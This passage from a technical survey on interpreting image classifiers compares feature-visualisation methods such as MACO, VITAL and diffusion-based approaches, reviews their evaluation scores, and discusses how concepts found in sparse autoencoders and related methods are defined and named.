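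Fel and colleagues used this objective with the Fourier method. Their Xplique library, which they develop in the DEEL research project, can also apply MACO to a concept vector. According to the library's documentation page *Feature Visualization*, users can raise the cosine similarity to a power, which is 2 by default. With a power of 2, the mixed image's score would fall to about 2.5, while the pure image's would stay at 5.

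Like a concept attribution map, the image doesn't show whether the concept raises or lowers the logit, because the objective uses g, not h. The objective may also encourage repetition. If g averages the activations over the grid, a picture with twenty dog eyes can score higher than one with two. MACO's crops probably add to this effect, because each crop has to activate the concept by itself.

The LENS website shows a MACO image and the top crops for each concept of the ResNet50. Fel and colleagues hope that two views of a concept will reduce confirmation bias, which is plausible if users look for disagreements between the two. For the astronaut photograph, an image of padded cloth without legs would count against the name "ski pants". But an image that looks meaningful is weak evidence that the network uses the direction as a unit. Olah and colleagues found that images for random directions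 also often seemed interpretable, though less often than images for single neurons.

### Transparency masks

Generated images often contain repeated or irrelevant patterns, which users may mistake for part of the concept. MACO's fixed magnitudes probably contribute to this, because they also fix the image's total contrast. In the four-pixel example, the squares of the pixel values add up to 1 in both rows. If showing a concept takes only a little of that contrast, the remainder must still appear somewhere in the image.

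Fel and colleagues therefore calculate a transparency mask, which fades out the less relevant parts. To find the gradient for the phases, the software has to calculate the gradient for the pixels first, because the phases affect L only through the pixels:

∂L/∂φ = (∂L/∂x)(∂x/∂φ)

MACO stores the size of the pixel gradient at each optimization step and averages it over the run, much as SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of a photograph. Pixels with a small average become transparent. This takes hardly any extra computation.

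The pseudo-code in Fel's thesis appears to compute the mask from gradients taken with respect to the image after random cropping. Adding these gradients directly would mix values from different places, so code that reproduces the mask has to map each gradient back to its position in the full image first.

The average used for the mask includes early steps, when the picture was still mostly random, so the mask may show a region that mattered only at the beginning. It therefore isn't quite a heat map of the finished image.

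### Feature inversion

In feature inversion, MACO's target is a photograph's activations at a chosen layer instead of a concept vector. It searches for an image whose activations match them as closely as possible. Information that the network discarded before that layer doesn't affect the activations, so the image need not reproduce it. Fel and colleagues used the penultimate layer of a vision transformer and compared the resulting images with the originals.

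If a dog's collar is missing from the generated image, the network may have discarded it by that layer, the search may have stopped too early, or the fixed magnitudes may have made the collar hard to draw. Many different images can also have nearly the same activations. After global average pooling, for example, an object's position in the generated image may be largely arbitrary.

Colour can be arbitrary for a similar reason. Fel and colleagues noticed "phantom objects" in some of the images generated for a vision transformer's logits. They attribute these to the network's insensitivity to hue, which they suggest it learned from training pictures with altered colours. Changing the hue of real photographs and measuring the logits would test that explanation more directly.

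Inversion could also help check a concept bank. For the astronaut photograph, one could invert both the original activations g(x) and CRAFT's reconstruction uWᵀ. If a spacesuit appeared only in the image made from g(x), that would suggest the bank had lost the features that distinguish the suit from ski pants.

### What the automatic scores measure

Researchers have often improved feature visualisation by changing a setting and looking at the resulting pictures. *Feature Visualization*, an essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems, points out that this makes human judgement part of the optimisation, and that researchers in the field don't usually fix their procedures in advance. Someone who prefers recognisable images may therefore end up with a method that produces recognisable images regardless of what the network computes.

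Fel and colleagues propose three automatic scores. They generated images for 500 ImageNet classes with two vision transformers, FlexiViT and ViT, and a convolutional network, ResNetV2. They compared MACO with the Fourier method and with optimisation of the pixels, both with ten kinds of random alteration:

| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility distance (lower is better) | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
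| | Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| | Pixels | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| | Fourier | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| | Pixels | 247.1 | 268.6 | 346.4 |
| Average transfer to six classifiers (higher is better) | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| | Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

The plausibility distance measures how far each generated image lies from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. FID compares the whole set of generated images with a set of photographs, using their activations in another network, Inception-V3, and would be zero if the two distributions were the same. MACO lowers the FID by about 8% on FlexiViT and 2% on ResNetV2, so its images are still far from photographs by this measure.

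The differences in transfer are much larger. Fel and colleagues measure transfer by giving the images to six other classifiers and counting how often they choose the intended class. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, recognised 96% of the images MACO generated for FlexiViT, compared with 52% of the Fourier images. MACO's images therefore contain many features that different networks associate with the class, and don't just exploit peculiarities of FlexiViT. *VITAL* (Gorgun, 2025) uses a related test, in which CLIP matches each generated image to descriptions of the classes.

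But an ordinary photograph of a white shark would do very well on all three scores while revealing nothing about FlexiViT. An accurate image can also score poorly. For the network that recognised wolves by snow, the right image for "wolf" might show only snow. It would be far from most photographs of wolves, and perhaps no other classifier would label it "wolf". Fel and colleagues excluded generative models from the comparison because the realism of their images would give these models an automatic advantage. The scores therefore measure realism and shared features better than they measure faithfulness.

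Fel and colleagues designed the scores only for images of logits, so these results aren't direct evidence about the images of CRAFT's concepts. The same applies to their experiment with people, which also favoured MACO.

### More natural images, lower logits

To find out which parts of MACO matter, Fel and colleagues removed them one after another on FlexiViT. The last column gives the logit that the images reached:

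| Version | Plausibility distance | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Without the mask and crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Without the mask, crops and noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without random alterations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

The plausibility distances are much lower here than in the main comparison, so figures can safely be compared only within this table. Fel and colleagues conclude that the mask has no significant effect on the scores, but removing it changed the plausibility distance by 46 points, while removing the noise changed it by 27.

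Fixing the magnitudes helps little by itself. Without crops and noise, MACO has a slightly better plausibility distance but a worse FID than the Fourier method without random alterations. The crops make the biggest difference to FID, and MACO benefits more from random alterations than the Fourier method does. The improvement therefore seems to come from combining random alterations with fixed magnitudes.

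The table also shows a trade-off between naturalness and the class logit, which falls from 11.7 to 5.12 as MACO's images become more natural. If the other logits stayed the same, this drop would make the odds of the class about 700 times lower. MACO's images are therefore far from the strongest possible inputs for the class. The trade-off doesn't always hold, though, since the full version of MACO beats the full Fourier method on all three measures.

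Someone studying how the network treats ordinary photographs has good reason to prefer an image without patterns that never occur in them. But the network does respond to those patterns, so someone worried about unusual inputs or deliberate attacks may need to see them.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the natural spectrum, particularly if the network relies on spurious features. For example, a scanner might leave a faint, regular grid on every picture of one disease, and a network might learn to recognise the grid. The grid's strength would be concentrated in a few waves, and MACO would hold the strength of those waves at the ImageNet average. MACO's image might then show a tissue-like texture instead of the grid, and a doctor could easily find it convincing.

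Averaging the magnitudes over the scans instead of ImageNet would help, but would still dilute a pattern that occurs in only one class. A more general check is to compare how strongly the target responds to the MACO image, to the best real crops and to an image generated without the constraint. If the MACO image activates a concept much less than the crops do, it has probably left out something the network uses.

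## How far generated images can be trusted

An image generated for the concept "ski pants" is meant to show what the network responds to in photographs. A natural-looking image may not activate the network the way photographs do, and even one that does may contain things the network doesn't use.

Unconstrained optimisation produces noisy images that activate the target strongly but mean nothing to a person. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) compares them to "neural illusions". MACO suppresses most of this noise, which makes its images look more natural but doesn't show how the network processes them.

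### Comparing the path through the network

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show unrelated patterns while its accuracy hardly changes. Most users needn't worry about sabotage, but an ordinary network might also process generated images differently from photographs.

To find out, Geirhos and colleagues used Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet) and generated images for class logits with the Fourier method. If the image for "cat" works like a photograph of a cat, it should activate many of the same channels on its way through the network, such as those for paws. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations of two pictures, which is 1 if the activations have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. They then put the result on a scale set by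 photographs:

score = (r_generated − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_generated is the average correlation between generated images and photographs of the same class, r_same is the average between photographs of the same class, and r_different is the average between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.32, 0.5 and 0.3, the score would be (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

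In the first two thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0. The activations for a generated cat resembled those for a photographed cat about as much as the activations for a photographed pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third. The experiment covered ten random classes with ten generated images each, because comparing all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing.

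Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images, which is somewhat stronger than their evidence supports. The correlation covers all of a layer's activations, including those that don't affect the logit, so a generated cat with no room or garden behind it may score low even if the network detects its eyes in the usual way. The correlation also compares activations position by position, which lowers the score of an image with small cats scattered all over it. But the scores were also low in the middle layers, where channels respond to parts of objects and a good generated image of a cat should produce activations similar to those from photographs.

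One objection is that any unusual picture might do as badly. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recalculated the scale with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, and from NINCO, whose classes don't occur in ImageNet. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more similar to each other than generated images were to ImageNet photographs. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because it compares unfamiliar pictures with each other rather than with ImageNet photographs. Two pencil drawings of a cat might produce activations that are similar to each other but very different from those of a photograph.

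An image can also pass this check and mislead. Geirhos and colleagues imagine training photographs in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic image of cows on grass would pass, but a user would conclude that the unit detects cows. An accurate image would show only grass, but would probably score lower because it lacks the cow.

Geirhos and colleagues didn't test MACO or images of concept vectors, which might do better or worse. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

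### What the strongest image can't reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also worked out what a user could infer from a perfect visualisation. Suppose the user knows which image gives a unit its highest output, which gives the lowest, and both outputs. The user then tries to predict the output for another picture. Two imaginary units that respond to a single pixel show the difficulty:

| Brightness of the pixel | 0 (black) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (white) |
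|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output of unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two units, A and B, could have outputs that range from 0 to 1 and visualisations that show black as the minimum and white as the maximum for both, even if medium grey makes A output 0 and B output 1. The safest guess from these images is that grey makes each unit output 0.5. That guess is wrong by half the range for both units, and anyone could have made it without seeing the images.

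The theorem generalises this example. Whatever rule a user applies to make predictions from the two images and their outputs, every unit has a counterpart with the same visualisation for which some prediction is wrong by at least half the range. The user can't even be sure whether a picture's output is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This remains true if the user knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network, or that its output only rises or only falls as the inputs increase.

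A guarantee needs much stronger assumptions. If the output is constant, or is a straight-line function of a single input, two points determine the whole function. With two or more inputs, even a weighted sum plus a constant can be impossible to recover. Knowing a limit on how fast the output can change helps only if the limit is small. ResNet50 ends in a weighted sum, but that doesn't help because the theorem concerns the whole function from pixels to output.

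The theorem covers the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces units that mislead people, although they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. People also have knowledge that isn't included in the theorem, for example that a unit that responds to one striped fabric will probably respond to another, so they may still be able to predict some units well. The theorem only rules out a guarantee that they can. Adding crops doesn't provide that guarantee, since two units can have the same ten strongest crops and respond differently to other pictures.

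If the theory is a useful guide, people should find simpler units easier to understand. For 84 units of Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the gradient turned in the first steps of optimisation and compared this with people's scores in an earlier experiment. People scored higher on units whose gradient turned less (a correlation of −0.36). But straightness over the whole path barely correlated with the scores (0.02), so the comparison is only weak evidence that a more linear network would be easier to visualise.

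### VITAL: matching real activations

VITAL, Gorgun's method, tries to give a generated image the same distribution of activations as a set of real reference images, instead of maximising a logit or a unit's activation. For a class, the references are 50 random training photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 crops that activate it most strongly, each from a different photograph.

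VITAL compares the distributions channel by channel. It sorts a channel's activations over all positions, averages the sorted lists of the references, and penalises the squared difference from the sorted list of the generated image. Suppose a channel for dogs' eyes has four positions, and the references' average list is (0, 0, 1, 4):

| Generated image | Sorted activations | Average activation | Mean squared difference |
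|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of eyes | (0, 0, 1, 4) | 1.25 | 0 |
| Eyes everywhere | (3, 4, 4, 5) | 4 | 8.75 |

Maximising the average activation would favour an image full of eyes, whereas VITAL's penalty favours a single pair. But sorting the activations discards their positions, so the penalty doesn't directly require the eyes to be in the right place. That may be why VITAL has trouble with complicated arrangements of parts, such as those of an ambulance.

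Matching every channel would also copy whatever else the references share. If a unit responds to beaks but most of its reference crops contain grass, the generated image would contain grass too. For inner units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit. It calculates this relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method CRP builds on. It can visualise a CRAFT concept in the same way by starting the propagation from the concept vector.

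Gorgun generated three images for each ImageNet class with five networks. The table shows how often the network under study and CLIP assigned the images to the intended class:

| Network | Own network, MACO | Own network, VITAL | CLIP, MACO | CLIP, VITAL | CLIP, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.4% | 99.9% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 66.1% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
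| DenseNet121 | 9.2% | 99.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3% | 99.8% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9% | 89.6% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

VITAL's lead is large, but its exact size is uncertain. MACO did much better in Fel and colleagues' own transfer tests, which used different networks and settings. Accuracy on the network under study also favours VITAL by design, because the network will nearly always assign a class label to an image whose late activations match those of that class.

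Results from DeepInversion, an older method that raises the logit and uses statistics of the activations, show why this accuracy isn't enough. ResNet50 recognised all of its images, and their FID was better than VITAL's (35.8 against 58.8), but CLIP recognised only 30%. Images can therefore closely resemble photographs in one network's activations and still be hard for another network to recognise.

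For 90 inner units of ResNet50, Gorgun compared the generated images with the 50 photographs that activate each unit most strongly. A score of 0.5 means that a generated image has an even chance of activating the unit more strongly than one of these photographs does. VITAL scored 0.56 and MACO 0.26. MACO's images usually activated the units less strongly than the photographs did, so they may well leave out something the units respond to.

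Gorgun also tested the images on 58 people. They rated how well images matched a class name or a set of crops that strongly activate a unit, and they described unlabelled class images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The descriptions are the most convincing result, because participants weren't given the class name. The match with crops is weaker evidence, since VITAL uses crops of this kind as references. Even a correct description, such as "wolf", shows only that the participant recognised the class, not whether the network relies on snow to identify it.

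A second study, with 42 people, came closer to testing understanding by asking participants to use the images to predict how changes such as covering part of a picture would affect a unit. For inner units, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL and 88.9% with MACO. For classes, they were right 100% of the time with VITAL and 92.9% with MACO. The percentages are consistent with each person answering three questions per method about inner units and one about classes. If so, the differences are 8 answers out of 126 for inner units and 3 out of 42 for classes.

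### Do the reference photographs bring the bias back?

VITAL's references show which objects occur together, so they can reintroduce the correlations that generated images were supposed to avoid. MACO uses only the average magnitudes of photographs, which don't contain this information.

For class images, the reference photographs largely determine the content, because Gorgun made the images in the table without relevance weighting and nothing in VITAL rewards a high logit. For the network that recognised wolves by snow, references showing wolves in snow would tend to make VITAL draw snow whether or not the network relied on it. If the references showed wolves on grass, VITAL would tend to draw grass even though the network relied on snow. The method then resembles feature inversion applied to 50 photographs at once, which shows what the layers record rather than what raises the logit.

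One of Gorgun's own experiments supports this reading. When Gorgun added 20 photographs from other classes to the references, CLIP's accuracy on the images fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, but ResNet50 still classified 99.9% of them correctly. The references had changed the images considerably, but ResNet50's labels did not reflect the change.

Gorgun also tried relevance weighting on classes. The image for "agaric", a mushroom, then mainly showed the cap and the colour of the spore print. Gorgun describes a trade-off between how easily people can interpret an image and how faithful it is to the network's reasoning, and chose the more easily interpreted images for the main comparison. Relevance weighting makes the images of inner units and concepts more trustworthy if the relevance scores are accurate. But it mostly filters what the reference crops contain, so VITAL is a poor tool for discovering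 a feature that none of them show.

### Exaggerating what is in a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that starts from a photograph x₀ and exaggerates whatever activates the target. It searches for the image x that maximises

L(τ(x)) − λ‖g₁(τ(x)) − g₁(τ(x₀))‖

where L is the target, g₁ gives the activations of an early layer, τ applies the same random crop and noise to both images, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0, the result drifts towards an ordinary visualisation, and with a very large λ it hardly differs from the photograph. The choice of layer matters as well. A penalty on pixel differences permits faint patterns all over the image, and a penalty in a late layer lets distortions and new objects appear.

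The method suits questions about a single picture. In one example, a network classified a barber's shop as a truck. In the exaggerated image, the folds of a curtain looked like the side of a truck, which suggests that they had misled the network. L can also be the dot product with a concept vector, so one could exaggerate "ski pants" in the astronaut photograph and see whether the fabric, the legs or something else changes.

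In a version of Geirhos and colleagues' check, the exaggerated images resembled photographs of their class more than those photographs resembled each other, on average across all layers. Part of this similarity comes from the method itself, because the penalty keeps each image close to an unaltered photograph, which would already score about as high as other photographs do.

The sources of the image are easier to tell apart with *Feature Accentuation* than with VITAL. The photograph supplies the layout and background, and the changes come from the gradients of the network under study, shaped by the Fourier method and the penalty. No second network is involved, so a user can compare the images before and after. But a change doesn't prove that the feature was already there. Exaggerating "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana produces bus-like features, although the iguana strongly lowers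 the school bus logit. A photograph that already shows the feature perfectly might not change at all. *Feature Accentuation* therefore adds a heat map as a transparency mask, and scales it using many photographs so that a picture without the feature can be blank.

Exaggerated images helped people only slightly in an experiment on pictures that activate a unit for unusual reasons. Participants chose which of two similar pictures would activate the unit strongly. They were right 58.4% of the time with exaggerated images, 55.9% with the photographs that activate the unit most and 50.3% without an explanation. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage (p = 0.021), but 58.4% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

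### Letting a diffusion model draw the image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, which lets it turn pure noise into a realistic picture. Almost every image made with such a model looks natural, so naturalness is even weaker evidence about the network under study.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) lets the classifier influence the picture only through words. A language model, BERT, fills the gaps in a sentence, Stable Diffusion turns the sentence into a picture, and the classifier scores the picture. BERT and Stable Diffusion stay fixed, and gradient ascent adjusts only a list of numbers that steers BERT's choice of words. Another model then describes the successful pictures and summarises what the classifier seems to rely on.

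The classifier therefore contributes only a few words. Stable Diffusion supplies the lighting, the composition and anything else that usually accompanies those words, such as dirt around a shovel. The final description might then attribute the dirt to the classifier. A user could test whether dirt affects the classifier by comparing its logits on pictures generated with and without dirt.

Words also limit what the method can express. A classifier that relies on a texture with no common name, for example, would be hard to explain with a sentence. Carnemolla and colleagues showed 100 people photographs on which heat maps marked the important regions, and asked them to compare these with pictures from the method and from DiffExplainer, an earlier method that adjusts the prompt without choosing actual words. People found the newer method's pictures closer to the photographs in meaning and context,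 but DiffExplainer's closer in shape, texture and colour.

Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, give the network more direct control over the image. At each step of the noise removal, they estimate the finished picture, compute its activations in ResNet50 or CLIP, and steer the process towards the activations the user specified. This is feature inversion with a diffusion model. It matches the activations closely, but the diffusion model fills in any details the activations don't determine. For example, it may draw a collar on a dog because dogs often wear them, even if ResNet50 had discarded the collar. Repeating the process with different starting noise helps somewhat, since a detail that appears in only some of the images can't be essential to the activations, but one that appears in all of them could still come from either the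 diffusion model or the network being studied.

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), the diffusion model is the network under study, which removes the problem of a second network. The method optimises a compressed version of an image to activate one of the model's internal features at a chosen denoising step, then decodes the result into pixels. However, the optimisation starts from an image that the researchers made by steering the model with the same feature. The final image may therefore partly show what the feature makes the model draw, which isn't necessarily what activates the feature.

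## What a concept is and how it gets a name

After looking at its crops, Fel and colleagues gave the name "saw blade" to one of the concepts CRAFT found for the class "chain saw". We can conclude that the network recognised a saw blade only if we assume that it represents a visual feature as a single direction, that the features in a picture simply add up, and that the name fits the direction. The explanation can look just as convincing when any of these assumptions is wrong.

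### Subspaces

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) defines a concept as a subspace, which can be a line, a plane or something with more dimensions. ACE found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea, but a plane might represent all three as variations of one concept.

MCD approximates the activation of each grid cell as a weighted sum of a few others. Activations that can approximate each other probably lie in the same subspace, so MCD groups them and uses PCA to find the main directions of each group. All directions at right angles to these subspaces form one extra concept, the orthogonal complement.

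Suppose a layer has three channels, a concept is the plane spanned by the first two, and the complement is the third. The activation (3, 4, 2) then splits into (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The length of the first part, 5, measures how strongly the cell expresses the concept. With the class weights (1, 0, −1), the two parts contribute 3 and −2, which add up to 1, the logit without its constant. Vielhaben and colleagues call this property completeness. It also holds for badly chosen subspaces, because the complement contains whatever they miss.

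They therefore also measure how much of the prediction the concepts cover, and report that MCD needs fewer concepts than methods based on directions. This is partly because a plane counts as one concept but holds as much information as two directions. Subspaces are also harder to interpret. For example, the activations (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0) express the concept equally strongly, but the first adds 5 to the logit and the second adds nothing.

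The split is unique only if the subspaces are independent. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two of them overlap, which isn't enough. Three different lines in a plane don't overlap, but a point in the plane can be split between them in many ways. A layer with 2,048 channels can have at most 2,048 independent directions, so this approach can't replace a bank of 32,000 concepts.

### Regions between landmarks

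*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a larger change. The paper studies DINOv2 with an archetypal autoencoder that has 32,000 concepts, eight of which are active for each patch. Such autoencoders are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that activations are sums of a few directions from a very large set, nearly all of them almost at right angles to each other. The learned concept vectors overlapped more than random vectors do, and some pairs, such as those for white and black shirts, pointed in opposite directions. But the overlap is weak evidence about DINOv2, because archetypal autoencoders tend to produce similar vectors anyway.

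An alternative to treating concepts as directions is to treat each patch's activation as a sum of several mixtures of landmarks, which are points in activation space. One mixture might combine landmarks for animals, and another might combine landmarks for colours. The weights within a mixture are non-negative and add up to 1, so a patch that is more "rabbit" has to be less "fox". A concept is then a landmark or the region around it. Suppose the landmark for "rabbit" is (4, 0) and the one for "fox" is (0, 4). If concepts were directions, (8, 0) would be twice as much "rabbit" as (4, 0). But if they are regions, the network never produces an activation like (8, 0), so increasing the coefficient that far reveals little about rabbits.

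The theoretical argument is based on attention. Each attention head computes weights that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of lists of numbers. The layer adds up the results of several heads, so its output is a sum of mixtures. However, a transformer also contains non-linear layers that the proof doesn't cover.

Fel and colleagues call their experimental evidence preliminary. In one test, the straight line between two patches' activations soon left the area where real activations lie, while a path through neighbouring activations stayed close to it. That path was almost certain to stay close, because it runs through real activations. The straight-line result fits poorly with the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which all patches use the same set of regions, because a sum of such regions contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result fits better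 if different patches use different sets of regions.

In another test, mixtures of only ten landmarks per image reproduced the activations with a lower error than the sparse autoencoder, even though mixtures are very restrictive. But the autoencoder uses one bank for all images, so the comparison favoured the mixtures if each image had its own landmarks.

If the hypothesis is true, nobody can recover the landmarks with certainty from one layer's activations, because different sets of landmarks can produce the same shape. Adding two shapes means adding every point of one to every point of the other, and a regular hexagon can be the sum of three line segments or of two triangles. One researcher could therefore report three groups of two landmarks and another two groups of three, and both answers would fit the data perfectly. Fel and colleagues suggest using earlier layers and the attention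 weights to decide between such solutions.

### Concepts that are active away from the object

For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, *Into the Rabbit Hull* found that one of the three most important concepts was active in most of the picture but not on the animal. Using RISE, Fel and colleagues found that the concept depended mostly on the animal and disappeared without it. They call it an "Elsewhere" concept, meaning roughly "the object is in the picture, but not here". Someone who looked only at the patches with the highest coefficients would see grass or a wall, and would probably call the concept "background".

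CRAFT's crops might lead someone to a different wrong name. CRAFT runs each crop through the network separately, so a crop of plain lawn, with no rabbit in it, should get a low coefficient. The highest coefficients might go to crops that show a small piece of rabbit and a lot of lawn, and someone could easily name the concept "fur in grass".

### Cones

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, still treat concepts as directions but study the concept cone, the set of all activations that a bank can produce with non-negative coefficients. For the earlier concepts W₁ = (2, 1, 0) and W₂ = (0, 1, 3), the cone includes W₁ + W₂ = (2, 2, 3) but not W₁ − W₂ = (2, 0, −3).

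CRAFT and sparse autoencoders both have such a cone. So do concept bottleneck models, which people train to predict labelled concepts first and then to compute the class from them. Rocchi and colleagues can therefore ask whether an autoencoder's cone contains the directions of human-labelled concepts. Their coverage score is the share of those directions' squared length that the autoencoder's vectors can rebuild. A second score measures how well a linear formula predicts the labelled concepts' coefficients from the autoencoder's. They compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones:

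| Network and pictures | Coverage, trained | Coverage, untrained | Prediction (R²), trained | Prediction (R²), untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, birds | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |

The untrained autoencoders score higher on coverage because random vectors point in all directions. In a plane, for example, you can reach every point by adding non-negative multiples of just three evenly spread vectors. So finding a labelled concept inside the cone is poor evidence that the autoencoder has discovered it. The trained autoencoders do better on prediction, although only slightly on the bird data.

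Another problem is that a bottleneck model's directions detect concepts, while an autoencoder's vectors rebuild activations. In the earlier example, the direction that detects concept 1, (20, 9, −3), lies slightly outside the cone even though the bank is perfect. Rocchi and colleagues advise using several scores together and treat the labelled concepts as only a partial reference.

### A test on 27 sparse autoencoders

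The linear representation hypothesis is usually taken to include the claim that the directions match concepts people can understand. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual quality measures for autoencoders indicate such a match. They trained three types of autoencoder, each with 12,288 units, on three networks and three collections of photographs, giving 27 combinations.

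Scoring a unit began with a captioning model, which described each square of pictures cut into a 4 × 4 grid. A language model received the captions and activations for five pictures that strongly activated the unit, and described what the pictures had in common. The language model then used this description to predict the activations in ten other pictures, five that strongly activated the unit and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, averaged over up to 200 units.

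| Autoencoder | Share of units active per patch | Variance explained | Average description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 50% | 93–99% | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit (adds one concept at a time) | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.35 |

The last column averages the nine results for each type. Good reconstruction didn't guarantee a good description. The description score also didn't correlate strongly with any other measure, including the similarity of a unit's top pictures. The hypothesis predicts few active concepts and little overlap, but sparser autoencoders had concept vectors that overlapped more. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure can verify that concepts are interpretable.

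This is a sensible conclusion about the measures, but the experiment provides less evidence about linearity. With 20% of units active, a TopK autoencoder describes a patch with about 2,450 concepts, although the patch has at most 768 activations. Only matching pursuit, with about 100 concepts, comes near the sparsity the hypothesis requires, and it got the best descriptions. The overlap measure also depends only on the most similar pair of vectors, so two near-duplicates among 12,288 are enough to make it high.

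For a given number of activations, the ReLU autoencoders' largest overlap was the same to four decimal places across all datasets, and about as large as expected from random vectors. Training may hardly have changed these vectors, yet the ReLU units got better descriptions than the TopK units did.

Low scores can also come from poor captions or from the language model. The scores do reflect something real, because in one setup shuffling the captions reduced the score from 0.35 to about zero. A small survey suggested that the same pictures were easy for both people and the language model to predict.

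### Four ways to get a name

A person who names a concept by looking at its image crops can use any word, including one for an unexpected feature such as jerseys. But the person names what stands out in the crops, which may not be what the concept responds to. The "saw blade" concept, for example, might respond to any row of metal teeth, or to freshly cut wood.

CLIP can name concepts in place of a person. CLIP-Dissect, which Chiaburu and colleagues summarise, takes a list of words from the user. CLIP scores how well each word fits each picture, and the method chooses the word whose scores best match the unit's activations. It always returns a word, even if none on the list is right. It might also name the Elsewhere concept "rabbit", because that concept is active somewhere in most pictures of rabbits, although it is inactive on the rabbit itself. MILAN avoids the list by searching for a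 free-form description, but it can still only describe the regions where a unit is active.

A language model can write a full sentence, as in the test of the 27 autoencoders. Its description of one unit trained on bird photographs was that the unit mainly responds to "green vegetation", including the veins of leaves. The examples given to the model included a patch of blue and white sky with an activation of 6 out of 10, higher than the 5 for a patch of grass. The description still scored 0.76, well above average. Vegetation and sky both surround the bird in bird photographs, so "background" might fit better. The unit might also represent an Elsewhere concept.

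The fourth way is to fix the vocabulary in advance. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) starts from experts' concepts and rules. For example, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body. The paper's method, FLUENT, trains a separate predictor for each concept. It then chooses the rule that best fits the predicted concepts and the classifier's label, accounting for how often each predictor is wrong.

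The label can outweigh the visual evidence. Take a simplified case with invented numbers and two rules, one requiring green for the sweat bee and one requiring no green for the bumble bee. Suppose that 30% of bees are green, and that the predictor misses green in 10% of green bees and correctly reports none in 80% of the others. The classifier answers "sweat bee" for 80% of sweat bees and 1% of bumble bees. If it answers "sweat bee" but the predictor finds no green, the weights are

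green rule: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.024

no-green rule: 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.0056

FLUENT would choose the green rule with 81% confidence and highlight the patch that most influences the predictor for green. This is a reasonable guess about the bee, but it could be entirely wrong as an account of the classifier. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the rule doesn't reconstruct the classifier's decision process.

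### Testing a name

A name is useful if it can be used to predict the coefficient in new pictures, including pictures chosen to prove it wrong. One could test "saw blade" with pictures of metal combs and zips, which have teeth but aren't saws, and of saws hanging on a wall, far from any wood. High coefficients for the combs or low ones for the saws would count against the name. A picture of a bird against a clear sky could test "green vegetation". A lawn without a rabbit would show that "background" is wrong for the Elsewhere concept. Random pictures are a weaker test, because most don't distinguish the name from the alternatives.

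Editing an image is meant to change one feature and keep everything else the same. Someone could paint out the blade and leave the log, or recolour the sweat bee's thorax, and see whether the classifier still gives the same label. But an edit can change more than intended. *Into the Rabbit Hull* used five kinds of edit to sort the 100 concepts most relevant to estimating depth, and found three groups, for perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture. However, the median blur meant to remove shadows also affected the texture group, and many concepts responded to several edits. A drop in a concept's coefficient after that blur therefore does not justify the name "shadow" by itself.

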